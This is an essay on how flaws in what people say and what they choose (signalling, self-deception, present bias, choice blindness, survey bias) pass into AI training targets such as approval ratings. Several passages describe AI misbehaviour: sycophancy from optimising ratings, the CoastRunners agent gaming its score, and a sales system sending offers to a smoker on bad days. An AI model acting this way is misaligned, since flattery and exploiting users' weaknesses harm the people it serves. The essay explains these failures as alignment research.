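# Human flaws passed on to AI by stated and by revealed preferences

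## What does it mean to aim an AI at what people say or at what they choose?

An AI system that acts on people's behalf needs some measure of what they want. Developers can build that measure from what people say or from what they choose, and the two often disagree. For example, a smoker might say he wants to quit but buy a pack of cigarettes every day. Suppose he has an AI assistant that does his shopping and keeps his calendar.

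If the assistant's job is to satisfy what he says he wants, it takes cigarettes off the shopping list and books him an appointment at a stop-smoking clinic. If he then types "get me a pack" at ten at night, it has two conflicting statements and needs a rule for which one counts. If its job is instead to satisfy what he chooses, it has years of daily purchases to go on, and his talk of quitting looks like a complaint that goes along with smoking. So it reorders before the pack runs out and finds a cheaper shop.

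Either assistant may be serving one of the smoker's flaws. If his wife is in the room, he may say he wants to quit so that she thinks better of him. This is signalling, which means saying or doing something for what it makes others think of you. Or he may sincerely believe he wants to quit and be wrong, because he likes to think of himself as a man about to quit. This is self-deception, a flattering or convenient false belief about one's own motives or wants. When he buys cigarettes, he may be acting against his own judgement of what is best, which philosophers call akrasia. He may also give extra weight to whatever comes immediately, so that at noon he drops the plan he made at breakfast. Economists call this present bias.

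### Stated and revealed preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "a person prefers X to Y". A stated preference is what a person says they want, in an instruction, a survey answer, a rating or a professed principle. A revealed preference is what a person's choices or behaviour, taken at face value, imply they want.

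Revealed preference goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the one she bought. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's purchases whether a change in prices had left her better off. Economists still infer preferences from choices, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most did not follow Samuelson in dropping mental states from the definition.

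Economists also collect stated preferences, mainly where there is no market to observe. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, describes surveys that ask people to value environmental improvements, changes in health and reductions in accident risk. A long-standing worry about such surveys is hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay or do and what they actually pay or do. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which applies the distinction to language models, says that statements tend to reflect ideals, intentions and socially desirable answers, while choices reflect a particular situation and its trade-offs.

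The target of an AI system is the quantity that developers train or set it to increase or satisfy. The smoker's purchases are a target if the assistant is rewarded for each one, but they are evidence if it only considers them when working out what would be good for him.

### Sorting the signals

An instruction is the plainest kind of stated preference. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) treat a person's written prompt to an AI agent as stated preference and the person's record of past choices as revealed preference. A prompt can fall short even when the person neither lies nor boasts. In their example, a traveller asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out had he thought of it.

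Stated preferences include survey answers and professed principles, such as the rules that members of the public propose for a chatbot. There is no settled view of what such principles should consist of. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) distinguishes values from preferences and rules, and defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to something else. Under that definition, a developer can ask people about choices they made according to their values, so a question about principles also draws on past behaviour.

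Data on revealed preferences consist of engagement, purchases and demonstrations. Engagement is measured use of a product, such as clicks, time spent, replies or return visits. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that many papers on recommender systems define the task as showing users the items they are most likely to engage with, on the assumption that users find those items most rewarding. In a demonstration, a system records a person driving a car or steering a robot arm, then looks for a goal that would make the recorded behaviour the best thing to do. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) classes it as revealed preference.

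Approval ratings are harder to classify as stated or revealed preferences. An approval rating is a person's judgement of an AI output, such as a thumbs-up or a pick between two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on these judgements. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their picks, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) still describes RLHF as the dominant but increasingly criticised way of aligning models. The rater states that one answer is better than another, but does so quickly and usually before anyone has acted on the answer, and in those respects the rating resembles a click.

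The literature is ambiguous about whether human feedback counts as stated or revealed preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues label direct comparisons between options "stated preferences". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), discussing systems that include language models, describes current practice as giving users what their choices or clicks suggest they want. It seems most sensible to count approval ratings as statements, but to expect them to share some of the faults of hasty choices.

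The mathematics makes no distinction at all. The usual model in this field, for purchases and ratings alike, is what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability that a person picks option $c$, $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the expected utility of that option to the person, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the picks are random, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. The model therefore allows only for random mistakes. People also make consistent mistakes, which the model treats as preferences. For example, if raters pick a flattering answer over an accurate one three times in four, the model with $\beta = 1$ assigns flattery $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, more units of utility than accuracy, because it cannot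 represent a consistent bias as a mistake.

### Flawed by what standard?

Here, a statement or a purchase is flawed when it departs from the person's considered preference, which is what they would want if informed, calm and reflecting. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists a similar standard, informed preferences (what a person would want if rational and informed), as a possible goal for AI alongside instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, interests and values. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, draw a related distinction between revealed preferences and "normative preferences", which represent a person's actual interests. They hold that treating the two as identical sometimes makes sense but often does not.

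The main argument for such a yardstick is that people can choose badly by their own standards. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* points out that most purchases are means to an end. Someone who picks a food for how it will make her feel can be wrong about its effect, and we can say so without overruling her tastes. A developer cannot avoid the problem by aiming the AI at instructions or intentions instead, since these, according to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), can be just as misinformed or irrational as preferences.

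Informed preferences are a contested standard. Gabriel notes that nobody observes them, so somebody has to apply a "corrective lens" to the preferences people show, and the choice of lens is not purely empirical. He adds, following Hume, that a person with full information and sound reasoning can still want to harm themselves or others, so even an informed preference can be a bad one.

Sugden goes further and argues that the ideas of "true preference" and "bias" have no empirical grounding. In one of his examples, you win a competition and can choose between €100 for certain and a 50–50 gamble between nothing and €250. You can see both prizes as gains, or you can see yourself as already €100 richer and the gamble as risking that €100 for a chance to gain another €150. Someone might well take the gamble under one description and the sure money under the other. This is a framing effect, a change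 in someone's answer or choice caused by how the options are described. Sugden thinks it is a mistake to ask which choice shows the true preference and which is biased.

He seems right about the competition prize, where more information and a calmer mood would settle nothing. The smoker is an easier case if he has said the same thing for years, sober and well informed, and regrets most packs he buys. Considered preference gives a verdict in some cases and none in others, and it does not always side with the statement. A man who has thought it through may decide that he would sooner smoke, and then it is his talk of quitting that misleads. (Whether statements or choices are more often the mistaken party is a separate dispute.)

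### Copying, optimising and correcting

The harm a flawed signal does depends on how a system uses it. In the earlier example, raters prefer flattery three times in four. A system that learns to predict and reproduce their choices will also pick the flattering answer about three times in four.

Tourists say in surveys that they care about animal welfare, but then choose attractions that treat animals badly. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) hypothesises that an AI agent that learned from human data may do both, expressing concern in conversation and disregarding animal welfare when it has authority to buy. The paper's benchmark tests what agents book, which cannot by itself show that they learned this behaviour from people.

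Optimising is different in kind. A system that maximises the utility in the worked example picks the flattering answer every time, because that answer always scores 1.1 units higher. It can also go beyond the answers raters have seen and find ones that flatter more effectively than any a human wrote. The result is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. The same logic applies to behaviour. A shopping system rewarded for sales might find that the smoker buys two packs if an offer reaches him late on a bad day, and it would then send more offers on bad days. It can do this by trying many offers and keeping those that increase sales, without any representation of addiction or weakness of will.

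Gabriel makes the general point that fully optimising for an almost correct target can still be disastrous. His example is an artificial agent that was rewarded for its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners and circled endlessly collecting points without ever finishing the race. Training for today's chatbots combines copying with optimising, because developers first train a language model to predict human text and then commonly train it further on approval ratings.

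A system can also treat the signal as evidence to be corrected. It would use both the smoker's statement "I want to quit" and his daily pack to infer what kind of person he is. This is difficult because several explanations fit. He might enjoy smoking and like to grumble. He might want to stop and be unable to. Or he might want the nicotine and also want to avoid lung disease, in which case a very capable assistant would look for a way to give him both, while a weaker one might just keep him supplied. Gabriel, citing the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, notes that any observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of possible goals, so the observer has to make assumptions about how rational people are. Correcting the signal is an attempt to avoid passing on the flaw, as copying and optimising do, but the available methods vary widely in how well they succeed.

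### Why designers cannot assume that humans are safe

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, a forum post from December 2018, the computer engineer Wei Dai gives a reason to doubt that human judgement is a safe basis for AI. Machine-learning systems go wrong on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them, and on inputs unlike those they learned from. He sees no reason to expect human values to hold up better. Even an AI that serves its users faithfully could cause such a failure by giving them so much power so quickly, or putting them in situations so new, that their moral development cannot keep up.

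Three days earlier he had argued that designers should not assume humans are safe and then try to show that a team of humans stays safe as ever more powerful AI systems join it. They should also ask whether their design makes human weaknesses worse than some other design would. One commenter objected that instinct protects people from the dangers of reflection, because a person can argue himself into a theory on which a class of people must die, and his gut will tell him it is wrong. Wei Dai answered that gut feelings formed on a narrow range of experience. He asked how they would help someone decide whether to switch off a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures had evolved by accident, or whether to do so when identical copies were running elsewhere. He later suggested using instinct and reflection to check each other.

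He argues by analogy and offers no experiment. But an ordinary shop, without any exotic inputs, is enough to pull the smoker's choices away from what he says he wants. Similarly, a tired rater on a deadline can pick the worse of two plausible answers. Both the purchase and the rating enter training as correct answers unless the designers have allowed for the chance that they are wrong.

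## Which flaws do people's statements carry?

What people say can mislead an AI system, either because they don't know what they want or because they know and say something else. Most of the evidence comes from psychologists and economists who wanted to know how far they could trust interviews and surveys. They have studied how people explain their choices, what people believe about their own motives, and what people say in front of others or when their answer has no consequences for them.

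### Limited self-knowledge

In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone said no.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental process behind a judgement. On their account, someone who has to explain a choice relies on a theory of what usually causes such choices. For example, a shopper who knows that people choose stockings for their quality says that she chose hers for that reason. Such explanations are often right because the theory is often right, but a stranger could have guessed them.

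They tested this with a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some of the 152 students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Cutting the description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported. But 86% of those who had read it said it had added to the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect, so those who had were no better at explaining their own reactions.

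People can also get cause and effect backwards. In another of their experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, although these were essentially the same in both. They insisted that these traits had made them dislike him. Something similar could happen when a developer asks people to score an AI's answers separately for accuracy and tone. A rater who likes the tone may raise the accuracy score and then sincerely explain that he liked the answer because it was accurate.

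Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't measure how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life.

### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden caught people explaining choices they had never made. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had picked and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

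In 354 trials, researchers switched the photos and gave people the face they had not chosen. People objected at the time in only 46 of these trials, or 13%. Counting every later claim to have noticed, the figure was still no more than 26%. Most people explained why they preferred the face in their hand, with as much confidence, detail and emotion as they showed for their real choices. Some named a feature that only the substituted face had, which cannot have been a reason for their original choice. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

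Choice blindness also occurs with tastes and smells. Hall and co-workers (2010) switched samples of jam and tea, and people caught no more than a third of the switches. Even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they caught no more than half.

People can also fail to notice when their stated moral principles are reversed. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements, then used a trick sheet to reverse two of the statements before participants discussed their answers. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor email now seemed to have agreed that they should. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the new position. Even when people had marked the very end of the scale, they missed nearly a third of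 the reversals. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the changes than the rest.

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used the trick during the 2010 Swedish general election. They asked people how they meant to vote and how far they agreed with twelve statements that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. The experimenter then secretly covered 113 participants' answers with a false set, altered enough to put each person in the opposite camp. People corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% endorsed a total score for the wrong side. When asked again how they meant to vote, 10% had switched coalitions and another 19% had gone from certain to undecided. The headline figure of 48% open to switching is generous because it also counts people who were undecided from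 the start.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the method to the task that produces approval ratings. Fifty online participants compared pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. After four of these choices, Wu showed each participant the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 switches. One participant had picked an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The substituted answer called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

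Wu treats this as a threat to the ratings themselves, which seems too strong because the participants had already made their picks before the switch, and rating platforms do not normally swap the answers. The result does undermine any written explanation a developer collects with the pick, and the hope that raters would catch a recording error. In the same experiment, participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%, and this is stronger evidence against the picks than the switch result.

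### How much do people know after all?

A good deal of evidence now indicates that choice blindness is shallower than it first looked. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, altered people's ratings of faces by three points on a ten-point scale. People missed about 41% of the alterations. But when told that some ratings had been changed and asked for their originals, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of trials. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a political version in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Their participants also felt less confident about the altered answers, including the ones they had not noticed.

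In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) argue that many participants notice that their choice has been switched but keep quiet. They ran two computer versions of the experiment with 64 people, measured their pupils, and afterwards asked them to point out the switched pairs. Pupils widened at the wrong pictures whether or not the person said anything. People later identified 83% of the switches they had not reported when the pictures were colour photographs, but only 29% when they were black-and-white faces. Across both experiments, the researchers estimate that people had noticed about 65% of the switches they did not report. Ten people in the photograph experiment never objected, and nine of them said they had taken the wrong pictures to be part of the experiment.

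A person who points out a switch afterwards may not have noticed it at the time, because she may have inferred it from what she has since learned. Still, it is no longer safe to assume that the 13% in the original experiment is the share of cases in which people knew what they had chosen.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, defend introspection more directly. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who had seen all of a person's choices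 were less accurate about the weights than the person was, which suggests that people did more than infer their tastes from their own behaviour. Participants were less good at reporting how they had combined the attributes into a choice.

These results conflict with the stockings experiment less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues gave people the list of attributes, and no shopper would think to include position on a table in such a list. Nisbett and Wilson themselves expected accurate reports when the real influence is obvious and plausible. So people probably know a fair amount about the considerations they weigh, but little about influences that never occurred to them as reasons. How strongly they prefer one option also matters, since *People confabulate with high confidence* (2021) links confident but false explanations to decisions based on little internal evidence.

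A system that took people's reasons literally would therefore do well on the listed attributes of a flat but badly on the stockings. It would look for better fabric when the shopper's choice had depended on how the stockings were arranged on the table.

### Self-deception

Nobody had anything to gain from being wrong about the stockings. *Self-Knowledge*, a review by Wilson and the psychologist Elizabeth Dunn, distinguishes such unmotivated limits on self-knowledge from motivated ones, in which people keep unwelcome thoughts out of awareness.

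The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 why a mind might deceive itself. Others may catch a liar because he looks nervous, contradicts himself or shows the effort of keeping two stories straight. Someone who believes his own story gives off none of these signs. If deceiving others brings an advantage, natural selection could favour minds that hide the truth from themselves when revealing it would harm them.

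Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson apply this idea to everyday life in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). They compare the conscious mind to a press secretary who explains decisions he didn't make and does his job better when he doesn't know too much about them. For example, they argue that patients say they want medical care for their health, but partly want it as a sign that others care about them. They cite the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, in which families with free care used considerably more of it than families who paid a share of the cost, but were on average little healthier.

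*Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), by Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele, may be the best experimental test of Trivers's idea. Its two experiments had 688 participants. After a difficult cognitive test, half of them learned that they could earn money by convincing other people, face to face, that they had done well. Before those conversations, everyone privately estimated their own performance. The people who expected to persuade others were more overconfident than the rest. The researchers also used noisy feedback to raise or lower some people's confidence at random, and higher confidence made people more persuasive.

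This is good evidence that the prospect of persuading others inflates people's beliefs about themselves. But it concerns test scores, and doesn't establish that people deceive themselves in the same way about what they want. The concept of self-deception is also disputed. The psychologist Robert Kurzban, replying to a 2011 article by William von Hippel and Trivers, objected that the mind has many parts, and that one part can hold a useful falsehood while another acts on the truth, so no single self deceives or is deceived. This dispute may not matter much to someone building an AI system, because the part of the mind that answers questions is wrong on either view.

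If Simler and Hanson are right about medicine, a health assistant that took its user literally would cancel every appointment with no medical benefit, and the user would lose the reassurance he went for. This might not be a mistake by the standard of considered preference. On reflection, some people would be happy to admit that they want reassurance, while others would be embarrassed and regret paying for it.

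### Signalling and social pressure

Someone who is signalling may not believe what he says. Researchers can measure this most easily when they can check people's answers against records.

C. Kirk Hadaway, Penny Long Marler and Mark Chaves compared the churchgoing people reported with attendance counts in *What the Polls Don't Show* (1993). In a telephone poll in Ashtabula County, Ohio, about 36% of Protestants said they had been to church in the past week, but counts from the county's churches implied about 20%. Among Catholics, 51% claimed weekly attendance in national polls, while counts from 18 dioceses implied 28%. The sociologists Michael Hout and Andrew Greeley later disputed these counts and argued for a smaller gap.

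A system that scheduled these people's Sundays based on what they say they do would book many of them into services they do not attend. Attendance counts can show only that people misreported what they did, and those people might still sincerely want to go to church every week.

The pressure can be much stronger than a wish to look respectable to an interviewer. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran calls misrepresenting one's wants because of perceived social pressure "preference falsification". Each person weighs the satisfaction of speaking honestly against the harm to his reputation or safety. That harm depends on how many others are speaking out, so each person has a threshold, the number of people who must criticize openly before he will join them.

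A small version of the model shows how badly public statements can track private opinion. Suppose ten people all privately dislike their government, and the number of other critics each needs before speaking out is 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. Only the person with a threshold of 0 criticises the government, so a poll finds nine supporters out of ten. Now suppose the threshold of one person falls from 2 to 1. She becomes the second critic, which prompts a third person to speak, and so on until nine of the ten are criticising the government. Publicly expressed support has fallen from 90% to 10%, although nobody's private view has changed. Kuran uses this mechanism to explain why the collapse of the communist governments in eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many participants.

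An AI system that learned what these ten people wanted from their public statements would act as if nine of them supported the government, when none did. More public statements would not help, because the insincere answers all err in the same direction.

### Answers that cost nothing

People usually don't have to act on their survey answers. Someone who says she would pay $50 to protect a wetland keeps the $50, and may enjoy having said she would give it. Economists measure the resulting hypothetical bias by making the same offer with real money and comparing what people say they would pay with what they actually pay.

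Estimates of how much people overstate their valuations vary. Across 29 experimental studies, they did so by a factor of about 3 on average. Across 28 studies with 83 comparisons, the median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was only 1.35. Averages and medians can differ a lot because a few comparisons produced very large ratios. The overstatement looks smaller for ordinary consumer goods. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) pooled 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by about 21% on average.

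The wording and design of the question make a large difference. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, reviewed over 500 articles and analysed 131 studies. They found that several techniques reduce the bias:

- In a choice experiment, people choose between options with different features and prices, so they do not have to name a sum.
- "Cheap talk" is a short script that warns people about the bias before they answer.
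- A certainty follow-up asks people how sure they are, and the researcher can then discount the unsure answers.
- Consequentiality means persuading people that their answers matter. According to Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*, this cut the difference between hypothetical and real spending by 95%.

Defenders of survey valuation put most weight on consequences. Suppose a programme is worth $v$ to a household and would cost it $t$ in compulsory tax, and let $p$ be the chance that the household's answer decides whether the programme goes ahead. Compared with answering no, answering yes is worth

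$$p(v - t)$$

to the household. If $p$ is above zero, the honest answer is the best answer, however small $p$ is. The tax has to be compulsory, because otherwise a household could vote yes to get the programme and then decline to pay. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) note that economists consider a single yes-or-no vote incentive compatible under these conditions, which means that people have no reason to misreport. They also point out its main drawback. A yes or no at one price yields little information about what each person would pay, so the resulting estimates can be imprecise.

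The argument is weaker if people also benefit from looking generous. Let $s$ be the value to the household of saying yes, whatever the outcome. The household now says yes whenever $p(v-t)+s>0$. Suppose it values the programme at \$20, faces a tax of \$50, and gets \$1 worth of satisfaction from a generous answer. If its answer has a 10% chance of mattering, saying yes has an expected cost of \$3, which exceeds the \$1 of satisfaction, so it says no. If the chance is 1%, the expected cost is only 30 cents, so it says yes to a programme it does not want at that price. In a large survey, any one person's chance of changing the result is tiny, which may be why telling people that their answers matter helps.

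Researchers disagree about how well these remedies work. Harry Foster, in a chapter that pools much of the same literature, writes that earlier studies offered no definitive insights for reliably eliminating the bias. Studies of cheap-talk scripts have also had mixed results. In *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, Penn and Hu (2019) suggest one reason: the scripts work better where the bias is larger. A study that started with little bias would therefore find little improvement.

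When people don't have to act on their answers, the answers can also be insensitive to scope, meaning they barely change with the size of the thing being valued. William Desvousges and colleagues, in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (1993), asked separate groups of people what they would pay for nets over oil ponds to stop migrating birds from drowning. The groups were told that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and their average answers were \$80, \$78 and \$88 respectively.

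The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others have suggested that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and name an amount that fits how they feel about it, so the number of birds hardly affects the amount. Taken literally, the answers imply that a household would pay 4 cents per bird in the smallest programme and less than a twentieth of a cent per bird in the largest. A system that used these figures to divide a budget would value a bird in the smallest programme about ninety times as highly as one in the largest. It would also rank a hundred small programmes above one large programme that saved as many birds.

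Defenders of the method fairly point out that this survey also told people what share of the bird population each programme would save, from much less than 1% to about 2%. Someone who attended to the percentages would have seen three small programmes. The economist Richard Carson reviewed other surveys and reports that in most of them, people do offer to pay more for larger benefits. So not every survey answer is insensitive to scope, but a system that receives only the number cannot determine whether the person thought about the quantity.

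### Errors of sincerity and errors of knowledge

People's statements about what they want can be wrong in two ways. A person may say something he doesn't believe, which is an error of sincerity, or he may be mistaken about what he wants, which is an error of knowledge. Privacy and real stakes can correct errors of sincerity, but they may do nothing for errors of knowledge.

People exaggerate their churchgoing less when they answer in private. Stanley Presser and Linda Stinson, in *Data Collection Mode and Social Desirability Bias in Self-Reported Religious Attendance* (1998), compared answers given to an interviewer with answers that people wrote down alone or entered in a time diary. Claims of weekly attendance were about a third lower without the interviewer. If true attendance is about half of what people tell interviewers, as Hadaway and colleagues thought, then privacy removes roughly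 two-thirds of the exaggeration. Some of the rest may come from people who think of themselves as churchgoers and answer accordingly, without thinking about the listener.

If Grassi and colleagues are right, many people in choice blindness experiments notice that they have been shown the wrong picture but don't like to say so. Much of what used to look like a pure error of knowledge is then an error of sincerity, and the remedy is to ask people directly whether the picture is the one they chose. Paying them to care more about their choices may not be enough. In the photograph experiment, half of the participants could improve their chances in a prize draw by choosing well, and they reported switches no more often than the others, although both groups were already highly motivated.

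Self-deception is harder to remove from people's statements. Schwardmann and van der Weele's participants gave their inflated estimates in private, with nobody there to impress. They were preparing for an audience they would meet later, and they already believed what they were going to say.

Survey valuations contain both kinds of error. A vote with real consequences gives people a reason to be honest and to think harder, but someone who has never considered what a duck is worth to her may still have no settled value to report. If the smoker is signalling to his wife, he will tell his assistant something different when she leaves the room, but if he has deceived himself, he will tell it the same thing.

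## Which flaws do people's choices carry?

An assistant that judges a smoker's preferences by what he buys avoids many of the errors in what he says, because he has to pay for every pack. But people sometimes buy things they would have refused a few hours earlier, and they can only buy what they know about and can get.

Taken literally, revealed preference rules out akrasia, because if preferring something just means choosing it, nobody can choose against their own preference. To call a choice a mistake, we need other evidence of what the person wants, and the most convincing is often a choice the same person makes at another time.

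### Present bias

In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) ask readers to imagine choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They suggest that, if asked in February, virtually everyone would pick the seven hours, but that on the morning of 1 April most people would put the work off. They offer this as a familiar experience and did not test it in an experiment.

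The standard economic model cannot produce this reversal. It multiplies the value of everything by a constant factor for each day of delay, so the ranking of two dates stays the same as both come closer. O'Donoghue and Rabin use a small modification that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed in 1968 and David Laibson took up in the 1990s:

$$U_t = u_t + \beta\sum_{\tau=t+1}^{T}\delta^{\tau-t}u_\tau$$

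Here $U_t$ is the value a person places on a plan at time $t$, $u_\tau$ is how good or bad things are for her at time $\tau$, and $\delta$ is the ordinary discount for each period of delay. The new term, $\beta$, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the value of everything in the future by the same proportion. If $\beta = 1$, the formula reduces to the standard model.

Suppose a late film brings a woman pleasure worth 6 tonight and tiredness worth $-10$ tomorrow, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$. At eleven at night, the film scores $6 - 0.5 \times 10 = +1$, so she watches it. A day earlier, both the pleasure and the tiredness were still in the future, so the film scored $0.5 \times (6 - 10) = -2$ and she would have refused it.

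A system that took her viewing as an accurate measure of her values would infer that the film is worth more to her than the sleep. It would queue another film every night, and each film would leave her 4 units worse off by the values she puts on the pleasure and the tiredness.

A system given those values could still go wrong by assuming that she discounts the future at a constant rate. A pleasure of 6 now outweighs a harm of 10 tomorrow only if $\delta$ is below 0.6 per day. At that rate, she would value anything a week away at less than 3% of its worth today, so the system would not put money into her pension. In fact, she cares about next year exactly as much as tomorrow.

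People's choices also depend on how they expect to behave later. O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish naive people, who expect to resist temptation tomorrow, from sophisticated people, who know they won't. Suppose a bottle of wine would give its owner 4 units of pleasure on Thursday, 6 on Friday or 10 on Saturday. An owner without present bias waits until Saturday. A naive owner with $\beta = 0.5$ waits on Thursday because Saturday's 10 counts as 5, which is more than 4. On Friday she opens the bottle, because 6 now is more than 5. A sophisticated owner with the same $\beta$ knows on Thursday that she would give in on Friday. Waiting is therefore worth only half of 6, or 3, so she opens the bottle immediately. She gets the least pleasure of the three because she predicts her own weakness correctly. All three owners like the wine equally, but a system that inferred their tastes only from when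 they opened it would infer three different tastes.

O'Donoghue and Rabin judge these choices by what a fully informed person would wish in advance about her own future behaviour, which they call the long-run perspective. This is close to considered preference. They admit that such comparisons are problematic in principle, since the model assumes that a person's preferences at different times conflict. Someone could also side with the woman at eleven o'clock, because people who plan their week on a Sunday may forget how much they enjoy films.

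### Paying for self-control

Some people use commitment devices to restrict or penalise their own future choices. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention alcohol clinics, weight-loss retreats and Christmas clubs, which are savings schemes that keep people's money out of reach until December. Someone who expected her preferences to stay the same would have no reason to pay for any of these.

Commitment devices are themselves choices, so a critic of revealed preference does not have to rely on people's complaints about their own behaviour. Someone who deletes a streaming app on Sunday and reinstalls it on Tuesday has revealed two conflicting preferences, and a system that takes choices at face value has no way to decide between them.

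Gym contracts are a well-documented example of people misjudging their future behaviour. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) analysed three years of records for 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Members who took a monthly contract at over \$70 a month, without a subsidy from an employer, went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than \$17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass cost \$100. Eighty per cent of them would have paid less for the same number of visits without the contract.

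A sophisticated member might choose the contract as a commitment device, since she is more likely to go when each visit is free. But most members probably just expected to go more often. In a small survey at a shopping mall, people who belonged to health clubs predicted 9.5 visits in the next month, while the average in the clubs' records was 4.17. At 9.5 visits, a monthly fee of \$80 comes to about \$8.40 a visit, which is cheaper than the pass. The contract would have been a sensible purchase for someone who went as often as these people expected to. (The people in the survey were not the ones in the records, so the comparison is only rough.)

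DellaVigna and Malmendier warn against inferring what people want from the contracts they pick. Anyone who assumed that gym members had chosen their contracts sensibly would have concluded that they exercised at least twice a week. A system that learned from the contracts would therefore book twice as many gym sessions as one that learned from the visits. Both systems would be following revealed preferences, but neither the contracts nor the visits show how often members would, on reflection, want to go.

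### Do addicts choose what they want?

Becker and Murphy (1988) make a serious case for taking addicts' choices at face value. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, they claim that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that addicts have stable preferences and take the future into account.

In their model, each cigarette adds to a stock of past smoking, which fades over time. A larger stock harms the smoker's health and earnings but also makes him want the next cigarette more. The full price of a cigarette is what he pays in the shop plus the value of the harm it will do him later. A rational smoker knows this and smokes only when the cigarette is worth the full price.

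Becker and Murphy show that this smoker would do several things that look irrational, such as quitting a strong addiction all at once. Present and future smoking each make the other more attractive, so his best plan can be to smoke heavily for years if the stock is above a critical level and to stop if it is below. If a health scare or a price rise makes smoking slightly less attractive, he may go straight from heavy smoking to none. He accepts the pain of withdrawal because the long-term gain is larger.

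They also explain why some people say they want to quit but don't, comparing them to single people who say they want to marry but are unable to. On their account, the smoker will quit when he finds a method whose long-term benefits sufficiently outweigh its short-term drawbacks, and his failed attempts are experiments with different methods. He may well be unhappy, since people often become addicted after a divorce or a death, but he would be unhappier still if someone stopped him from smoking. If they are right, the assistant that reorders his cigarettes is helping him.

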